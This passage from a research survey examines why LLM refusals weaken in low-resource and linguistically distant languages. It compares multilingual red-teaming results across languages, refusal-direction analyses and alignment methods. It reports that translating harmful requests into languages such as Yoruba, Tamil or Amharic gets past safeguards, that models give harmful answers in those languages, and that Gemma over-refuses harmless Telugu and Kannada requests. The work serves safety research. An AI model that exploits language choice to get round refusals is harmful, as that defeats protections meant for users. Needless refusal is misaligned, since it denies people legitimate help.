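Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, and its speakers mix the two freely. It has little written text, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the major Nigerian language with the least support from language technology. It is therefore one of the few languages that fit the cell of the two-by-two comparison for languages close to English with little text. Yoruba is a natural comparison. Both languages use the Latin alphabet and subject-verb-object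 order, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of vocabulary. The study gives no resource classes.

The researchers wrote or adapted 400 harmful English requests, a hundred in each of four categories. A native speaker translated them into Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba. Native speakers then scored a 30% sample of the replies, 120 per model in each language, for harm and for whether the model had understood the request. The table gives percentages in the order English, Pidgin, Yoruba.

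| Model | Refused | Harmful answers | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69, 67, 55 | 13, 12, 6 | 98, 98, 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47, 37, 1 | 18, 23, 41 | 50, 55, 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38, 36, 0 | 16, 31, 31 | 74, 68, 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34, 27, 1 | 13, 28, 1 | 99, 87, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21, 8, 0 | 34, 46, 11 | 82, 50, 8 |
| Aya 101 | 5, 4, 0 | 60, 48, 25 | 68, 52, 28 |

Of the four categories, requests for harmful instructions are the closest to what most safety studies test. In this category, the six models together refused 52% of requests in English, 52% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. Yet they also gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba (12%) than in English or Pidgin (27% each).

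Only 24% of the Yoruba replies in this category were refusals or harmful answers, compared with 79% of the English replies. Annotators judged that the models understood 38% of these requests in Yoruba, 60% in Pidgin and 69% in English. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the request, and Aya 101 sometimes repeated a Yoruba greeting over and over. As with GPT-4 in Hmong, poor comprehension kept the rates of both refusals and harmful answers low.

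The models that did understand Yoruba are a better test of whether refusals carry over. Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and refused 55%, compared with 67% in Pidgin. With 120 replies in each language, chance could just about explain that gap. Chance can't explain the gap for GPT-4o mini, so understanding a language is evidently not enough for refusals to work in it. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused 1% of them and gave harmful answers to 41%, while in Pidgin it refused 37% and gave harmful answers to 23%.

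The comprehension scores may also be misleading. The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, fewer than in Yoruba. The model surely reads English better than Yoruba, so the annotators probably counted some of its short refusals as failures to understand.

Refusals of harmful instructions were as strong in Pidgin, which has very little text of its own, as in English. This favours the distance explanation, or at least one based on shared vocabulary. But a model trained on a vast amount of English has in effect been trained on most of the words in Pidgin, much as Dutch text helps with Afrikaans. If English text counts as data for Pidgin, the data explanation also predicts this result.

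The advantage also depends on the kind of harm. When asked for cultural stereotypes, the models refused 9% of requests in Pidgin and 18% in English. Of the Pidgin replies, 44% were harmful, compared with 26% in both English and Yoruba.

### Singlish, Malay and Tamil

Singlish, the colloquial speech of Singapore, is also based on English, but this gave no clear protection in a test of hateful language. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Malay, an Austronesian language written in the Latin alphabet, and Tamil, a Dravidian language with its own script. The test also included English and Chinese.

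They gave six models three tasks. One, a fill-in-the-blank test, measured bias against particular groups, not refusal. In the other two, the model replied to a hateful statement in a conversation or turned such a statement into a tweet, and GPT-4o mini labelled each reply or tweet as hateful or not. The share labelled hateful is a kind of unsafe response rate, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model refused, because a polite reply also counts as safe. The last two columns average the published rates over the six models, leaving out a second version of the test that showed the models hateful examples first.

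| Language | Relation to English | Prompts for each task shown | Hateful replies | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Same | 2,563 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| Singlish | English-based | 2,314 | 2.1% | 42.9% |
| Chinese | Unrelated | 2,144 | 1.7% | 35.8% |
| Malay | Unrelated | 1,581 | 2.4% | 35.1% |
| Tamil | Unrelated | 1,871 | 4.5% | 44.8% |

The conversation task produced few hateful replies, and most of those came from two models, Mistral and SeaLLM. SeaLLM's developers had tuned it for Southeast Asian languages, yet its rate of hateful replies was 14.6% in Tamil and 8.8% in Singlish. In the tweet task, four of the six models wrote hateful tweets more often in Singlish than in Malay. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote them for 0.1% of the English prompts, 9.0% of the Malay ones, and 36% of both the Singlish and the Tamil ones.

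Hu and colleagues link the pattern to limited training data. But Chinese did no better than Malay in the tweet task, despite having far more text, and Hu and colleagues concede that Llama's high rate in Chinese doesn't fit this explanation. The amount of text in Singlish is also hard to define, for the same reason as in Pidgin.

The prompts may explain more of the differences in refusals than distance from English or amount of data does. The prompt sets vary in size and content between languages, and the Singaporean ones include local slurs and expressions that a model may not recognise as hateful, even when the rest of the sentence is nearly standard English. The worst results in the Pidgin study were in a similar area, stereotypes about Nigerian groups. Shared vocabulary may help a model recognise a request for dangerous instructions, because the key words are often the same in English,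 but it may help much less with insults that only make sense locally.

### Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages

Indian languages offer a better test of whether being related to English matters. Hindi, Bengali and Gujarati are Indo-Aryan languages, a branch of Indo-European, and so are distantly related to English. Tamil, Telugu and Kannada are Dravidian and unrelated to it. All six put the verb last and use scripts of Indian origin, so word order and script complicate the comparison less than usual. However, they differ in how much data is available. On the scale by Joshi and colleagues, Hindi is in class 4, Bengali and Tamil are in class 3, and Gujarati, Telugu and Kannada are in class 1. The fairest pairs are therefore Bengali with Tamil and Gujarati with Kannada.

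*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 199 harmful requests in English and five of these languages. It mainly examined whether models refuse more when told they are being tested. The table gives refusal rates from the paper's baseline, in which the models were not told this.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
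| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 77.9% |

Both Qwen models refused less in the Dravidian languages. The gap between Bengali and Tamil was almost 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B, too large to be due to chance with 199 requests, and under 6 points for Qwen3-32B. Gemma refused more in Telugu and Kannada, and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built from a Mistral model, showed hardly any pattern. In a regression over all the test conditions, none of the five languages differed significantly from English for Sarvam-M.

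The differences between models are hard to reconcile with a general effect of language family, because Tamil is as far from English for Sarvam-M as for Qwen. Each developer's choice of training text or safety examples could produce such differences, but the study can't show which did.

Some of the refusals are also doubtful. The automatic judge counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, so confused replies could raise the refusal rate here, whereas they lowered it in Ivanova's test. Gemma also refused 12.5% of harmless requests in Telugu and 14.5% in Kannada, against 1.0% in English, so its high refusal rates in those two languages partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. A native Telugu speaker disagreed with 68 of 320 labels, each time seeing compliance where the judge had recorded a refusal. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the disagreements.

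Qwen2.5-72B had a different problem, hitting the length limit in 12% to 22% of its replies to harmful requests in the three Dravidian languages, but in at most 0.5% in English, Hindi and Bengali. The limit was already higher for Indian scripts, which take more tokens for the same content. The model may just handle the Dravidian languages badly, which would fit both the data explanation and the distance one.

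*Lost in Translation?* covers both Gujarati and Kannada. It tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 280 harmful requests per language, and Llama-3.3-70B judged the replies.

| Language | Branch or family | Refusal rate | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 39.3% | 4.7% |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 40.7% | 10.4% |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 29.9% | 10.2% |
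| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 21.4% | 21.1% |

Gujarati and Kannada score the same on both measures. Gujarati's results differ greatly from those of its relatives, and its unsafe response rate is more than three times Hindi's. If family distance drove the results, Gujarati should score close to Hindi, and Kannada, which is unrelated to both, should score differently.

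Data volume explains Hindi's lead but not the position of Assamese, which has less web text than Gujarati but half its unsafe response rate. One reason could be that the model did not understand the Assamese prompts well, since about 60% of its replies to them were neither refusals nor harmful. Another could be script. Marathi shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, and Assamese uses almost the same script as Bengali, which has much more text, while Gujarati and Kannada each have their own. This matches the pattern with Belarusian and Tajik, where a related language with much more text seems to help when it uses the same letters, but the script explanation is a guess from six languages.

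### Did an earlier study find an effect of distance?

*Lost in Translation?* presents its conclusion as support for an earlier finding, which it credits to Wang and colleagues, that safety weakens with linguistic distance from English across 16 typologically diverse languages. But the paper it cites, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023; published version 2024), tested ten languages and did not measure linguistic distance. *All Languages Matter* attributes high unsafe response rates to small shares of pretraining text.

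Its results also don't closely follow how related each language is to English. Professional translators prepared 2,800 test items in each language, most of them originally written in Chinese. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 18.3% of the items in Hindi and 37.4% in Bengali, both relatives of English, but only 8.1% in Chinese and 9.2% in Arabic, two unrelated languages. The rate in German, a close relative, was 14.7%.

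Word order fits the results better. Averaged over the four models in the study, the three least safe languages were Bengali, Hindi and Japanese, the only three of the ten that regularly put the verb last. Hindi and Bengali also had the smallest shares of training text, so either word order or the amount of text could explain their results. Comparing Japanese with Chinese separates the two explanations, at least roughly, because both languages are unrelated to English and each made up about 0.1% of the training text of GPT-3, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for ChatGPT's undisclosed mix.

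| Model | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.1% | 21.0% |
| PaLM-2 | 21.6% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA-2 | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Vicuna | 10.6% | 39.8% |

All four models were less safe in Japanese than in Chinese, as the word-order explanation predicts. But the rates come from an automatic judge, which weakens the evidence. When human annotators checked 250 ChatGPT replies per language, they found 10.6% unsafe in Japanese and 5.8% in Chinese, a gap only slightly too large to be explained by chance. The developers may also have used more safety examples in Chinese than in Japanese. The models date from 2023, and the test set includes attempts at manipulation as well as plain requests.

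### Four West African languages

Hausa is an Afro-Asiatic language, and Yoruba, Igbo and Igala are Niger-Congo languages, so none of the four is related to English. All four have subject-verb-object order and a Latin alphabet. Standard measures would put them at similar distances from English, so distance would not explain differences in refusal rates between them. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four languages and reports refusal rates of about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, against 90% in English.

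Faruna notes that this order roughly follows the amount of text online. By that account, Yoruba has the most of the four, while Igala, with about two million speakers, has almost none. Igala is closely related to Yoruba, but that evidently wasn't enough to bring its result level with Yoruba's. However, the test used only 14 requests per language, so the difference between the two is about three replies, and a 95% interval for Igala runs from roughly 13% to 65%.

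The drop in refusals from English to the other languages is no more reliable. The English requests were direct, while the others had a cultural framing, such as a request for folklore, so the comparison mixes a change of language with a change of wording. The program that detected refusals searched for English phrases such as "I cannot" and would miss a refusal in Hausa. The paper's drift scores also don't match its formula, which is 1 minus the ratio of the language's refusal rate to the English rate. For Igala, the formula gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates.

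When people scored matched requests in the Pidgin study, the gap between English and Yoruba was much smaller, at 14 points, for an earlier version of the model.

Afrikaans would be the most useful African language for this question. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) includes both Afrikaans and isiXhosa, but its human-led tests cover only 26 conversations per model in Afrikaans and 9 in isiXhosa. When the study used plain single requests, language did not significantly predict harmful answers.

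### Distant languages with plenty of text

If distance from English were the main obstacle, refusals should be weak in Chinese, Arabic and Korean regardless of how much text those languages have. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) includes a baseline of plain harmful requests in ten languages, with 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from an older set, AdvBench. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o gave unsafe responses in seven of those languages, with the HarmBench rate first. It uses the study's own resource groups, not the 0-to-5 classes.

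| Language | Related to English | Verb last | Resources | Llama 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Same | No | High | 13.5%, 3.7% | 4.0%, 0.2% |
| Chinese | No | No | High | 12.5%, 5.8% | 5.5%, 0.2% |
| Arabic | No | No | Medium | 13.5%, 8.1% | 5.5%, 0.2% |
| Korean | No | Yes | Medium | 24.0%, 8.1% | 5.0%, 0.4% |
| Turkish | No | Yes | Medium | 28.0%, 12.7% | 6.0%, 0.2% |
| Bengali | Yes | Yes | Low | 38.0%, 18.7% | 8.0%, 0.8% |
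| Telugu | No | Yes | Low | 49.5%, 35.2% | 4.0%, 0.0% |

On HarmBench, Llama was about as safe in Chinese and Arabic as in English. Its rate of unsafe responses in Bengali, the only other Indo-European language in the table, was nearly three times as high. On AdvBench, Llama was somewhat less safe in Chinese and Arabic than in English, but still far safer than in Bengali. Ancestry matters less here than the amount of text. Llama did better in Bengali than in Telugu on both sets, but this could be because Bengali has more text or because it is related to English.

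Word order could still have an effect. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet and has at least as much web text as Arabic, yet Llama was less safe in Turkish than in Arabic on both sets. The other five models in the study were also less safe in Turkish on HarmBench, though the difference for GPT-4o was half a point. Korean and Arabic have similar shares of web text, and Llama's unsafe response rate was 10.5 points higher in Korean on HarmBench but identical on AdvBench. Official support can't explain Llama's gaps, because none of the three languages is among the eight Meta lists for Llama 3.1.

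The verb's position may not be the cause, because Turkish and Korean also build long words from many endings, which affects how a tokeniser splits them. Welo Data compared 78 low-resource languages and found no meaningful effect of word order. If grammar does matter, it may matter mostly in languages that a model handles moderately well.

GPT-4o's results don't clearly support either explanation. Its rates of unsafe replies on HarmBench ranged only from 4.0% to 8.0% in these languages, and Telugu, which is unrelated to English and has little text available, had the same rate as English. The difference between Bengali and Telugu is eight answers out of 200, and it is in the opposite direction from Llama's. Atil and colleagues don't count confused replies as unsafe, so a low rate in Telugu doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused.

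### What each comparison favours

The pairs that test ancestry mostly favour data. Vocabulary and word order each have some support, with the reservations in the last column.

| Comparison | Favours | Main reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba and Tajik | Data over family | The unrelated language, one class higher, had much stronger refusals, but word order also fits |
| Chinese and Arabic against Bengali | Data over family | Clear in Llama 70B, slight in GPT-4o |
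| Gujarati and Kannada | Data over family | Same class and same rates, despite different families |
| Tajik and Bashkir | Data over family, weakly | Similar rates, but both near the maximum |
| Pidgin and Yoruba | Distance (vocabulary) | Holds for harmful instructions, unless English text counts as data for Pidgin |
| Chinese and Japanese | Distance (word order) | Models from 2023, and a smaller gap under human review |
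| Arabic and Turkish | Distance (word order) | Word structure and tokenisation could also explain it |
| Bengali and Tamil | Neither | A large gap in only one of four models |
| Belarusian and Yoruba | Neither | Family and data predict the same result |
| Bengali and Telugu | Neither | Family and data predict the same result, and GPT-4o reverses it |
| Singlish against Malay and Tamil | Neither | The prompts differ between languages |
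| Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala | Neither | 14 requests per language |
| Afrikaans and isiXhosa | Neither | 26 and 9 conversations per model |

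## Closeness to English inside the model

Distance from English and the amount of training data could affect refusals through the same process, even though matched pairs are used to test them as rival explanations. A model may process a language much as it processes English either because the two languages are alike or because it was trained on a lot of text in that language. If refusals depend on how similarly the model processes the two languages, measuring that similarity directly should predict safety transfer better than distance or data volume.

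### Matching sentences across languages

A language model processes text through a few dozen layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Representation alignment is how similar these activations are for the same sentence in two languages.

One way to measure how close a language is to English inside a model is sentence retrieval. For example, researchers take a Korean sentence, find the English sentence with the most similar activations, and check whether it is a translation. With 200 sentence pairs, guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so high accuracy means the model represents the same meaning in similar ways in both languages.

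In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models against toxicity in English alone. They then compared how much toxicity fell in each of 17 languages with how well each model matched 200 toxic prompts in that language to their English translations. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for two sizes of BLOOM, another multilingual model, and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Matching accuracy thus accounted for between 35% and 61% of the variation in toxicity reduction between languages. These estimates are rough, because with 17 languages the 95% confidence interval for mGPT's correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9.

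In mGPT, the languages with the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity were Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, Dutch, Swedish and German. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls. Li and colleagues attribute the strong results to the Latin alphabet, subject-verb-object order, shared vocabulary and membership of the Indo-European family. They attribute the weak results to dissimilarity to English and a lack of data, since these four languages had the fewest pretraining tokens of the 17 languages. Distance and data predict nearly the same ranking, so the correlation can't separate their effects.

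Czech is the most informative of the 17 languages. Like English, it is Indo-European, uses the Latin alphabet and usually puts the verb between subject and object, yet it was grouped with Korean and Arabic. This suggests that data, or perhaps vocabulary, explains the grouping, but the evidence comes from only one language.

The study also suggests how alignment could work. In mGPT, the researchers identified 36 units, out of 196,608, that make toxic words more likely in several languages at once. English training reduced the units' activity in every language. When they turned these units down directly, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. A unit can respond to a Spanish insult as it does to an English one only if the model represents the two similarly. But Neplenbroek and colleagues found the link between alignment and toxicity in only some of their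 models.

### The refusal direction

For refusals, researchers usually measure something narrower than the alignment of whole sentences. They record a model's activations on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and position in the text, and average each set. The refusal direction in language *L* is the difference between the two averages:

- *r*(*L*) = average activation on harmful requests in *L* − average activation on harmless requests in *L*

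The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as both being in Thai. Two languages can therefore occupy quite different regions inside a model and still have the same refusal direction. The subtraction works best if the model represents harmfulness separately from the language of the request, an assumption that *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tests and qualifies.

In the invented example below, each activation has two numbers instead of thousands.

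| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Refusal direction | Cosine similarity with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 |
| Language A | (1, 6) | (3, 6) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Language B | (1, 9) | (2, 12) | (1, 3) | 0.32 |

In language A, harmful and harmless requests are separated in exactly the same direction as in English, but they are only half as far apart. In language B they are further apart than in A, but mostly in directions unrelated to the English one.

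*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the study that Ivanova extended, found that real languages look more like A than B. (A different team wrote *All Languages Matter*.) The study tested 14 languages from seven families. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Changing a model's activations along the English direction also changed its refusals in the other languages, and directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. For instance, Gemma failed to refuse 58% of harmful Yoruba requests, and strengthening the English direction cut that share to 28%.

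The Thai and Chinese directions did not work much worse than the German one. This counts against the simplest version of the distance explanation, in which refusals learned in English have no counterpart in unrelated languages.

Refusal directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also carried over to other languages, but the Yoruba direction mostly did not. It carried over better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do. So a language's refusal direction may match those of other languages only if the model already refuses reasonably often in that language.

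### Weak separation outside English

Parallel directions don't guarantee equal refusals, as language A shows. Wang and colleagues attribute weak refusals outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which they measured with the same score Ivanova used. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model did not refuse, followed by the separation score.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
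|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

English has the best separation in all three models, but the other languages' scores fit the explanation only in Gemma. In Llama, harmful and harmless requests are better separated in Yoruba than in German, although the model failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight group, which raises the score even when that group lies close to the harmless one. German's score in Llama is also hard to explain by distance or data, since German is closely related to English and has plenty of text, yet its separation is slightly worse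 than that of Chinese or Thai.

After Yoruba, Korean and Japanese had the weakest refusals of the 14 languages in all three models. Llama failed to refuse 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 25.0% in Japanese. They are also the only two of the 14 languages that regularly put the verb last. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause in Japanese, which has a lot of web text. Yet Llama's separation score is higher for Korean (0.25) than for German, so if word order weakens refusals in these languages, the score doesn't show how.

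Word order can't be the whole explanation either. Aziz and colleagues used the same requests for these languages with a different judge, and found that Llama refused 50.5% in Korean and 57.0% in Japanese, but 67.0% in Hindi and 68.0% in Persian. All four languages put the verb last, and Hindi and Persian have less text than the other two. Language family would explain the difference in Llama, since Hindi and Persian are related to English, but not the difference in Qwen, which refused 77.3% in Korean, 80.8% in Japanese and about 67% in Hindi and Persian.

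### How much of the English signal remains

A study of four African languages seems to contradict the finding of parallel directions. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and wrote a second version of each to suit local culture. The researchers then calculated how much of the English refusal direction each language keeps:

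- Retained component = (*r*(English) · *r*(*L*)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English)) × 100%

The dots stand for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the invented example, language A retains (4 × 2 + 0 × 0) / 16, or 50%, and language B retains (4 × 1 + 0 × 3) / 16, or 25%. Multiplying the cosine similarity by the length of the language's direction divided by the length of the English one gives the same figure. A negative value means that harmful requests in that language score lower on average along the English direction than harmless ones.

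The table gives the retained component for the direct translations.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. The culturally adapted versions gave similar results, so unfamiliar wording is not the main problem. Distance from English has no clear effect either. Twi, Hausa and Swahili all use the Latin alphabet and the basic word order of English, but their values are mostly as low as Amharic's. Distance also can't explain why Swahili retains 27% in Llama and nothing in Qwen.

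The low values come mainly from a difference in direction rather than length. Dividing each retained component by its cosine similarity with English shows that the African directions are 28% to 60% as long as the English one, so they would have retained that share of the signal if they had been parallel to it. But their cosine similarities with English are between −0.15 and 0.14, except for Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

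### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. Wang and colleagues mostly tested languages with plenty of text. Yoruba, the only one that clearly lacked it, was also the exception to their findings. They warn that these findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

The two teams also averaged different requests. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, separately in each language. Their directions therefore describe refused requests, which makes the similarity across languages less surprising. Oppong and colleagues kept all the harmful requests, and their models had only about a 1% chance of beginning a standard refusal.

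A difference of averages can mix the model's recognition of harm with its preparation to refuse. These nearly always occur together in English, but a harmful request in Twi may produce some recognition and no refusal. The Twi direction would then lack part of what the English direction contains.

The harmless requests also differ. Wang and colleagues translated one set of English requests into every language, while Oppong and colleagues used a different source for English than for the African languages. The Twi examples, for instance, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi text. Subtracting these harmless requests may therefore capture differences in topic, length or format as well as harmfulness. The direct and culturally adapted versions both subtract the same harmless examples, which could be one reason their directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95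 to 0.996.

A 2026 study by Aziz and colleagues helps decide between the two results because it covers Amharic and Swahili in two of the same models, Llama and Qwen. Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages, scored every request along it, and measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one, where chance is 50%. The rate was above 85% for most of the 23 languages, and even the lowest rates among low-resource languages were far above chance.

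This is hard to reconcile with the negative values in the table, which mean harmful requests scored lower on average. The studies measured Llama at different layers and used slightly different directions, but they measured Qwen at nearly the same depth. Aziz and colleagues also translated a single set of harmless requests into every language, so mismatched harmless examples are the most likely cause. The figure of under 10% probably understates how much these languages share with English, though nobody has rerun the calculation with matched examples.

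Harmful requests scored lower on the shared direction in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which a model refuses. This is consistent with refusals being weak in those languages even though the directions are parallel. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger change.

A shift in scores can't explain every failure. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that reads a model's activations and adjusts them when it detects harm, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. The average refusal rate for harmful requests in these languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were requests that the classifier missed. In Qwen, about two thirds were requests that it flagged but the model still answered. For Amharic, the classifier flagged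 83.6% of harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were flagged and not refused.

So a model's activations can contain information about harm without leading to a refusal. It is also possible that the classifier found a pattern the model hardly uses.

The same experiments are also a small test of whether distance between low-resource languages matters. Examples from one such language often improved the classifier's results in another, but Aziz and colleagues found no consistent pattern by language family or script. In Gemma, examples from a different language worked almost as well as examples from the same one. With six languages, the experiments could have detected only a strong pattern.

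### Does better alignment cause more refusals?

A measure that depends less on how tightly requests cluster might predict refusals better than the separation score. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) measures how far harmful requests lie from the region that harmless ones occupy, then compares each language's margin with English's. The gap between the two margins correlated strongly with unsafe response rates. Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to close this gap brought unsafe response rates in low-resource languages close to zero.

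Training that changes a model's activations is better evidence than a correlation, because a language's distance from English and its amount of pretraining text stay the same. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved safety across languages by adding a training goal that makes a model's representations of different languages point in the same direction. *LASA* (2026) ties safety training to the part of the model that represents meaning most independently of language, which lowered the average unsafe response rate in Llama 3.1 8B from 24.7% to 2.8%.

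These results show that a model can refuse requests in a language despite a lack of pretraining text in that language. They are weaker evidence that misalignment caused the original failures, since extra safety training can improve refusals in several ways at once.

*Who Bridges Safety?* traces chains of connected units that contribute to refusals and compares them between English and nine other languages. Languages that share more of these chains with English had lower unsafe response rates. Disabling the shared chains in Qwen3-8B raised the average unsafe response rate on AdvBench-x from 33% to 92%, while disabling a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Disabling all the chains, including the unshared ones, raised the rate to 83%, less than disabling the shared chains alone, so the sizes of these effects are hard to interpret.

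*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that boosting a model's safety-related units worked well for languages whose units overlapped with those used for English, but did little for languages that relied on largely different ones.

### What a mediation test would need

These studies suggest that a language's distance from English and its amount of training text affect alignment, which in turn affects refusals. The evidence for these links is uneven. The experiment that trained multilingual BERT on two amounts of text supports the effect of data on alignment. The evidence that distance affects alignment is mostly correlational, such as the ranking in mGPT, where languages far from English also had less text.

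Testing the whole chain takes a mediation analysis, which uses two regressions. With *p* as the unsafe response rate, they are:

- alignment = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × distance + *a*₂ × log₁₀(data)
- log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × alignment + *b*₂ × distance + *b*₃ × log₁₀(data)

If alignment explains the whole effect, *b*₁ should be clearly negative, and *b*₂ and *b*₃ should be close to zero. The part of distance's effect that passes through alignment is *a*₁ × *b*₁. For example, if *a*₁ were −0.5 and *b*₁ were −4 (invented values), a language 0.2 further from English would have an alignment score 0.1 lower, which would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.5. A clearly positive *b*₂ would mean that distance also weakens refusals in some other way.

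The main difficulty is that safety training may itself create alignment. If a developer teaches a model to refuse in German, the German refusal direction may come to match the English one. The Yoruba exception could have arisen this way too, since the Yoruba direction matched the English one worst in the models that refuse least in Yoruba. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure alignment on ordinary sentences before any safety training, then train the model to refuse in English alone and test it in the other languages.

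A regression that includes alignment with English would still need dozens of languages, a model with a known mix of pretraining data, and controls for translation quality and tokenisation. If sentence retrieval measures alignment poorly, some of alignment's effect will appear to come directly from distance or pretraining data.

Finally, the model must still give harmful answers often enough to study. Most of the internal measurements come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier, and some newer models rarely give harmful answers. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B did so for 0.6% of requests translated into Amharic, and GPT-OSS-20B for 2.3%. Olmo-3.1-32B would suit the test better. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, and its unsafe response rates range from 3.0% in Chinese to 25.8% in Albanian, with Amharic at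 7.8%. Amharic has a lower rate than Albanian even though Albanian is related to English and Amharic is not, so the experiment would also have to check whether Olmo understands Amharic well enough to give a harmful answer.
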